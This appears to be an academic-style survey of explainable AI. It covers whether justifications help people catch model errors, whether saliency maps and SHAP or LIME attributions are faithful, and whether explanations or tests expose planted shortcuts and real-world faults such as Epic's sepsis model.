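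Every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment had access to the evidence, so we can't tell how people would have done without it. The experiment therefore can't establish their conclusion that this access let people evaluate the system's output successfully, whichever explanation they saw. People were about twice as likely to use a correct verdict as a wrong one, but they also paid attention to the system's stated certainty. They still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

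Evidence is also a weaker check than a route through a maze because the evidence may be wrong. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some took statistics in a document as a sign that its source was respectable.

### Measuring error verifiability

Language models can justify almost any answer in fluent prose, so it would be useful to know whether their justifications help readers to catch mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of this, which they call error verifiability. A rater first sees a question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers then obtain a second judgement from a rater who also sees the justification. They sort the answers into four groups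 and calculate how often the second judgement is right in each:

- *a*: the answer is wrong, and the first judgement missed it.
- *b*: the answer is wrong, and the first judgement caught it.
- *c*: the answer is right, and the first judgement rejected it.
- *d*: the answer is right, and the first judgement accepted it.

The score is the plain average, (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/4. A score of 1 would mean raters who read the justifications were always right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater believes every justification it gives. The rater's judgements are 90% accurate, but *a* and *b* are 0 while *c* and *d* are 1, so the score is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

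Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on 19 university students, using 40 answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. Overall, the students were right in 127 of 152 judgements (83.6%) when they saw only the answer and 123 of 152 (80.9%) when they also saw the justification. The justifications didn't noticeably help, but a difference of four judgements is too small to show that they did harm.

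The larger tests used three small language models as raters, whose judgements agreed moderately with the students'. These raters judged seven models on five sets of questions. The table gives the results for four of the seven models on two of the sets.

| Model | School arithmetic: correct answers | School arithmetic: verifiability | Competition maths: correct answers | Competition maths: verifiability |
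|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |

More accurate models mostly had lower scores, mainly because raters tended to accept their wrong answers. Llama4-Maverick's result on competition maths is a clear exception. The low scores are also based on very few mistakes. Each set had 200 questions, so DeepSeek-V3 got only about three of the competition problems wrong, and those three answers determine half of its score. A strong model's few remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

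Better evidence comes from following one model through its training. Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 65.9% to 82.2% when its developers trained it to produce responses that people prefer. During the same stage, the second judgement's success at catching errors the first had missed fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent, including wrong ones, and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

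Adding new information to the justifications reliably helped, but rewriting them as numbered steps, in simpler language or in a more hesitant tone did not. For maths, a model compared each response with other responses to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification and marked the errors, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. Readers who can't check a claim themselves then have to trust the fact-checking model, so this second method doesn't make a justification checkable in the way a maze route is.

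### An answer that was easy to check and hard to understand

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample with the company's language model Fable 5. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials, formulas built by adding and multiplying, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the function is reversible near that point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function is reversible everywhere.

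The counterexample turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, the result is plainly (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2, which makes both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal to −1/2:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
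- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so nobody can recover the input from the output. The only other thing to check is that the determinant is constant, and a short calculation shows it is −2 everywhere.

In the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but writes that the formulas look like "a massive miracle". Each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust, yet the determinant's roughly 1,300 possible coefficients besides the constant term are all zero.

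In most of his post, Tao tries to make this less mysterious. The formulas amount to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. This explains why several inputs can share an output, and a third input does also give (−1/4, 0, 0). The function is still reversible near each input because, after a small change in the cubic, you can still tell which bracket was the linear factor. The construction works only if a certain set of these pairs of factors has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can confirm by calculation that it does, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

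Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen also worked on this gap. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, they complain that the AI gave no explanation with its answer. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of those combinations.

Mathematicians could accept the result without waiting for any of this, and without knowing how Fable 5 arrived at it. They could even leave the checking to proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, programs that check every step of a proof against the rules of logic once someone has written it in a formal language. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the formulas in Isabelle and report that checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. A person still has to make sure that the formal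 statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but the program can then check the proof just as reliably even if nobody understands it.

As in a maze, the check works in only one direction, because a single example can refute the conjecture but can't prove it. One example refuted it in three dimensions, and by extension in more. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, mathematicians will need a general proof to show it.

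### Predictions that nobody can check

By contrast, a judge can't verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, even if an AI highlights every relevant line in the defendant's file and describes its own calculation perfectly. Age and criminal record are related to the risk, but they don't determine what the person will do. Four of the studies in Fok and Weld's table concern predictions of this kind. All four explained the predictions by showing which features mattered, and none found complementary performance.

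An explanation can still expose a typing error in the defendant's data, but correcting the error doesn't let anyone check the new prediction. Waiting for the outcome doesn't always help either, because if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, no one can find out what he would have done if released.

Fok and Weld point out that such cases make it hard even to define good use of an AI. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. By the usual definition, the bank was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though it could not have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the bank by its strategy, which is good if it relies on the AI or its own staff depending on which it can expect to be more accurate.

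If the bank can judge them only by their past records, it will choose the same one every time, so it will do exactly as well as the better of the two.

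## Whether post-hoc explanations are true to the model

Contesting a loan refusal or repairing a model requires an explanation that is true to the model, even if nobody can check the prediction itself. Afroogh and colleagues hold that a black box's explanation is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". These two cases differ because researchers can test an explanation whose faithfulness is unknown. They have done so, mostly for feature attributions, using experiments, deliberately rigged models and mathematical proofs.

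### Heat maps of a network with random weights

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradients look noisy, so other methods process them into cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network's layers.

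Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if the map looks the same once that learning is erased. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they redrew the maps and measured how much they had changed. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels but does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

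The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights broader regions using one of the network's last layers. But maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines shapes without using any model. An outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the output "bird", so someone judging by eye can easily be fooled.

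Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. With random weights, the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the output, no longer matched the original map. The bird was still visible, though, because multiplying almost anything by a picture of a bird produces an image that looks like a bird.

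Failing the test is good evidence that a map won't help anyone debug a network. Passing is much weaker evidence that it will, because a map of fresh random noise would also pass by changing every time. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports later experiments showing that attributions can point to a shortcut the model does not use.

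Defenders of saliency maps reply that only some methods fail the tests, and only on some images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random one. The 2018 paper did not claim to be a final verdict on existing methods, and researchers still use its test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025),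 for example, applies it to a new kind of map.

### Models built to fool the explanation

The random-weights test assumes that nobody is trying to cheat. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to use a biased model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that discriminates in realistic cases but not in artificial ones.

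The team tried this with data on Florida defendants, crime in US communities and German borrowers. Its biased models used only race or sex. LIME ranked an unrelated feature as most important in nearly all the test cases. SHAP was harder to fool but still missed the bias in most cases. The models designed to fool SHAP sometimes differed from the original biased model on real cases.

So when a developer has a motive to hide something, a LIME or SHAP explanation that shows no problem doesn't establish that the model has none. We can infer little from the experiment about models from honest developers, although any model can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. The experiment also doesn't show that such a bias is hard to find by other means. The biased model for the Florida data rated every Black defendant, and nobody else, as high-risk, so a regulator could expose it by counting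 the ratings for each group, as Krishnan recommends.

Oh avoids the problem by defending post-hoc explanations only for models that researchers can examine freely, which excludes a company's secret system. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. A regulator could also use several methods, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but would then need to know what to do when the methods disagree.

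### Explanations that contradict each other

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the results often conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

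The team then compared six methods on the same predictions. For a model that sorts news by topic, it compared each method's 11 most important words. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of these words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. The methods shared more of their top features on the Florida data, but this means little because the team compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists share at least three.

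When two explanations disagree, both may still be true. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score as 2*a* + *b*, and an applicant has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. The gradient is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, because one more unit of *a* would add twice as much to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 for *a* and 5 for *b*, because *b* contributed more to her score. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, but both are correct because one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

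This accounts for some of the pattern that Krishna's team found. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. The methods in the first pair disagreed with those in the second.

Practitioners don't seem to choose between conflicting explanations by asking which question each method answers. In one study, about two dozen practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

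*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still be wrong in the same way.

### What an attribution can't settle

The applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would raise her score. People often use attributions to answer such questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such conclusions can fail to improve on guessing.

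Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs: Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].
- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

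SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A one-feature model shows why this causes trouble, because completeness determines that feature's score. Let *x* be income in units of 50,000 euros, so *x* = 1 for the applicant, and let the baseline be zero income. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
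| *x* | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 3*x* − 2*x*² | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 + \|*x* − 0.5\| | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 |

In the top two rows, income gets the same score, but a raise would help the applicant under one model and hurt her under the other. In the bottom row, income gets a score of zero, although a raise would help her as much as in the top row. The score depends on what the model does at an income of zero, which has nothing to do with whether a raise would help her.

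The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when feature *j* moves by up to δ from its current value. According to one hypothesis the output follows a function *g*₀, and according to the other it follows *g*₁. She may use any decision rule, but the attribution is her only evidence. Specificity is her chance of answering correctly when *g*₀ is true, for whichever such model gives her the most trouble. Sensitivity is the same for *g*₁. Then, for every complete and linear method,

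specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing by coin toss gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The theorem requires that some baseline inputs lie outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes ones that combine either behaviour inside the range with different behaviour outside it. Neural networks normally meet these conditions. The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near *x* and any desired score, it constructs a model that has both.

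This result is about the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. They checked whether an attribution showed which direction to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh, though, because it was about single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

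A defender can reply that the attributions in the table are all true, since they correctly give the difference between the applicant's score and the score of someone with no income. The mistake is to use them for a question about small changes, for which the gradient is better suited. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and they similarly recommend deciding on the question first and then choosing a method that directly addresses it.

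The most direct method is often to run the model again with a different input. For example, to find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, one can change those pixels at random and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, any noticeable effect must extend over a range of pixel values, so enough random attempts will find it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 attempts would catch over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, without false alarms. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

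### The cost of a guaranteed explanation

Some researchers have given up on scores and look for explanations that come with a guarantee. A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles a prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set *S* is sufficient for the input *x* if

*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*.

Suppose a bank approves everyone except people who have debts and no guarantor. For an applicant with debts and a guarantor, the guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval. She can rely on that without knowing anything about the bank's model.

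Finding a short sufficient reason among all the possible sets of features can be hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies how the work grows with the size of the problem. For linear models, the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction can be found efficiently. For decision trees, finding it is NP-complete, like the colouring problem in the previous section, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. For neural networks it is probably harder still. The result for trees is surprising because anyone can follow a tree's path to its answer. The questions along that path form a sufficient reason, but many of them may be unnecessary.

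Studying a network's insides runs into the same problem. Oh cites a 2025 proof by Adolfi and colleagues that finding concise circuits is typically NP-hard or worse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

These proofs rule out a general tool that quickly finds the shortest guaranteed explanation for every prediction of every network, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They concern exact answers in the hardest cases. If a model has only ten features, a computer can try every subset of them, and an approximate explanation may be good enough. The proofs also don't show that any particular LIME chart is wrong.

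One way to make the task easier is to accept explanations that hold with high probability. But then adding a relevant fact can make an explanation worse, so a program that builds explanations one fact at a time can go wrong. In the bank example, suppose all four combinations of debts and guarantor are equally common. With no information about the applicant, her chance of approval is 75%. Learning that she has debts lowers it to 50%, and learning that she also has a guarantor raises it to 100%.

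*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that this can't happen when the explanation is an average over all applicants. The chance that two applicants who match on the known facts get the same decision averages 62.5% with no facts, 75% with debts and 100% with both facts, and it never falls when a fact is added. Given a fixed data set, a computer can therefore efficiently find a set of features that settles decisions with the required average probability and contains nothing superfluous. This holds for any model, including a neural network. For a single prediction, the same task remains NP-hard. The applicant can learn which facts usually settle the bank's decisions, but there may be no efficient way to find a minimal set that settled hers.

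### Features that help without being informative

An attribution can mislead people even when it describes the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) examines suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions although they are statistically unrelated to what it predicts.

The following example simplifies one of theirs. Half of all patients have a disease, and half are old. The disease is equally common among young and old patients, but the disease and old age each raise blood pressure by one unit.

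| Patient | Blood pressure, *X*₁ | Age, *X*₂ | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Old, ill | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best model is *X*₁ − *X*₂, which is always right. Age alone doesn't help predict the disease, but without it the model couldn't distinguish a sick young patient from a healthy old one.

SHAP usually takes a shortcut and treats the features as independent. To explain the diagnosis of the young, ill patient, it then compares her with the average blood pressure of 1 and the average age of 0.5. Her blood pressure is average, so it gets a score of 0. Her age gets −(0 − 0.5) = 0.5. The chart would show her youth as the only reason for the diagnosis, although young people are no more likely to be ill. A more careful version of SHAP, which accounts for the link between age and blood pressure, still gives each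 feature a score of 0.25.

LIME, integrated gradients and several other popular methods also assign importance to suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many of them did badly on artificial data for which the right answer was known. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that showing only the top few features usually doesn't help; in the example, age would be at the top of the list.

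The SHAP chart is faithful to the model, which does subtract age, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from it. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might reject a perfect model. An auditor who sees that a hiring model uses applicants' sex might accuse it of favouring men, when it is removing the effect of sex from another measurement. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose requiring methods used for such purposes to credit a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

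This criticism also applies to the readable models that Rudin recommends. The formula *X*₁ − *X*₂ is simple, but a person can't tell from it why age is included without knowing how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data. Rudin's main point still holds, because the formula is exactly what the model computes.

Some methods meet the new requirement under certain conditions. Pattern scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output, so in the example blood pressure gets a positive score and age gets zero. Two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to more complicated models. But an engineer who removed age because it scored zero would ruin the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single method can serve both the doctor, who wants to know which features carry information about the disease, and the engineer, who wants to know which ones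 the model uses.

### Testing explanations by intervention

The best general reply to these criticisms is that researchers can test an explanation. If a method marks certain features as important, they can delete those features and see whether the model performs worse. Some also retrain the model without the features, to make sure that the drop in performance isn't caused only by giving the model inputs unlike its training data. Retraining requires access to the model's training, which an outside auditor rarely has.

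Such tests catch explanations that have nothing to do with the model, such as edge detection, but not explanations that rank suppressors highly. Deleting age from the blood pressure model makes it worse, so a chart that puts age first passes the test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of faithfulness have the same flaw as the methods they are supposed to judge.

The result also depends on what someone changes. If a clerk edits only the age in a patient's file from young to old, the model's output falls by one. If the patient actually ages, her blood pressure rises too and the output stays the same. Editing the file is the right test for a loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model treated her file. A doctor who wants to know what would happen to the patient also needs to know how her other measurements would change, and rerunning the model on an edited file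 won't show that.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by creating data whose correct explanation they already know. Haufe and colleagues describe a benchmark that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, so that a correct heat map has to highlight the lesions. They warn that artificial data can't reproduce everything about real patients. The benchmark can therefore show that a method fails, but not that it will work on real scans.

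## Whether explanation or testing finds hidden faults

Researchers have studied whether explanations or tests are better at revealing a hidden fault, often using models in which they had planted the fault themselves. An engineer inspecting a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for, unlike researchers who add an artificial lesion to a brain scan and so know where a correct heat map should point.

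### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known success for explanations comes from the paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

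The team showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

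| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. They also judged only a bad classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one. This shortcut was easy to spot, since snow is visible and both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it by themselves.

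Testing the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass could also have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of collecting such pictures.

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed how badly an ordinary test can mislead. The classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting", so they trained a second version on messages with many of those words removed. To test both versions on text from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages in each category.

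| Classifier | Correct on newsgroup messages | Correct on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the newsgroup test would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. The team recruited online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. After comparing explanations from the two classifiers, most workers picked the cleaned one. Other workers improved the original by marking words in its explanations for deletion. After three rounds, which took a worker about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

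None of these workers had seen the web pages. They could find the fault because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. But the team needed the web pages to confirm that the workers had chosen correctly, and to measure how much the fault had reduced accuracy.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues asked in 2022 whether explanations also help an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds in photographs. In each case they planted a shortcut in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but people may not notice the blur.

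The team first had to make sure that a network really relied on its shortcut. It took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how often the answer changed to the planted class *j*:

score = P(answer is *j* with the shortcut | answer was not *j* without it).

If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of adult hands changed 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The team counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. This check tests behaviour and needs no explanation of the network, but it requires knowing which shortcut to add.

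The team then tried three kinds of explanation:

- Heat maps, from four feature-attribution methods.
- Concept activation, which measures how much a network's predictions depend on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The team used a method called TCAV.
- Training point ranking, which lists the training images that influenced a prediction most.

Explanations could often confirm a shortcut that someone already suspected. When an X-ray had the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but neither method reliably revealed the blur. Training point ranking responded to all three shortcuts, but only someone who already knew the shortcut could choose the right image to examine and recognise what the listed images had in common.

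The heat maps were less helpful to an engineer who didn't suspect a shortcut and might look only at images without it. The team compared the heat maps of faulty and sound networks on such images, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. For the bone-age networks, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps did look different. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer who has only the faulty network has no maps from a sound one to compare.

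Heat maps also raised false alarms. When the team gave tagged images to sound networks, which ignored the tag, the maps often highlighted it anyway. For dog photographs, the team compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.81 for sound networks and 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag on one of these photographs was therefore very weak evidence that the network used the tag. TCAV was less prone to this mistake.

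Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
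|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Even with a warning, only people who used TCAV rejected the faulty network. Requiring a rejection is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad models out of hospitals. But among people without a warning, those who saw heat maps or TCAV gave the faulty network a lower median rating than the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough to make people reject the network.

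The wolf experiment doesn't contradict these results. The students there looked at pictures that contained the shortcut, and many already suspected it.

### Signs of a fault that people can't see

Some explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a classifier. They planted three shortcuts in simple computer-generated pictures of shapes: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each shortcut they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones. They then trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing.

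The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

1 − *D*,

where *D* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different the explanations of faulty and sound networks are. *D* is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the team reported the share of correct answers instead. Guessing would get 50%.

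With heat maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on flat shapes and about 99 to 100% on three-dimensional ones. With the other two kinds of explanation, it was right 57 to 89% of the time. On three-dimensional shapes, it detected a faulty network from heat maps at least 98% of the time even when the picture contained no shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, though a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

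Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo's team used. In one toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for revealing a known shortcut, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000. This is a reason to be careful with the similarity scores above, but it doesn't affect the study with 200 people.

The reply has a serious weakness, though. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, so the people who built it already knew about the shortcut. To build such a detector for the X-ray classifier from hospital A, someone would have to train dozens of networks that rely on the tag. Anyone who had thought of the tag could instead paste it onto an X-ray and see whether the output changed. Still, the experiment shows that the explanations contained information about the shortcut, so researchers may find a better way to extract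 it.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Ordinary tests can also miss serious faults. One example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018 to calculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

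*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluates the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model ranked a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it only 63% of the time, substantially less often than Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, or about one for every eight stays it flagged. In only 183 of those 843 cases had the patient not already received antibiotics in time.

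A test can only show how well a model predicts the label that the testers chose. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis of its tool wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The researcher considers those codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order can predict sepsis correctly but too late to be of much use. A test that ignores the timing will still count that prediction as a success.

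Anyone who could read the model could have seen this fault. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and is one of the simplest kinds of model to follow. The Michigan researchers worried about its opacity, but only because it was proprietary. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the factors could have objected before a hospital started using the model. But the list of factors would not have shown her that the model would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

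Testing before release could have caught the problem if it had covered several hospitals, identified sepsis by clinical signs, and compared the time of each warning with the time doctors first acted. Testing at one more hospital might not have been enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model gave scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

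Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria and discarded predictions made after a patient had met those criteria. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

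| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The new one still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. It adds together many decision trees, so it is harder to read than the formula it replaced, but it did better at every site. This supports the view that models should be judged by their results. The comparison doesn't show that complexity caused the improvement, because Epic had also fixed problems with the original and every site had adjusted the new version to its own past patients.

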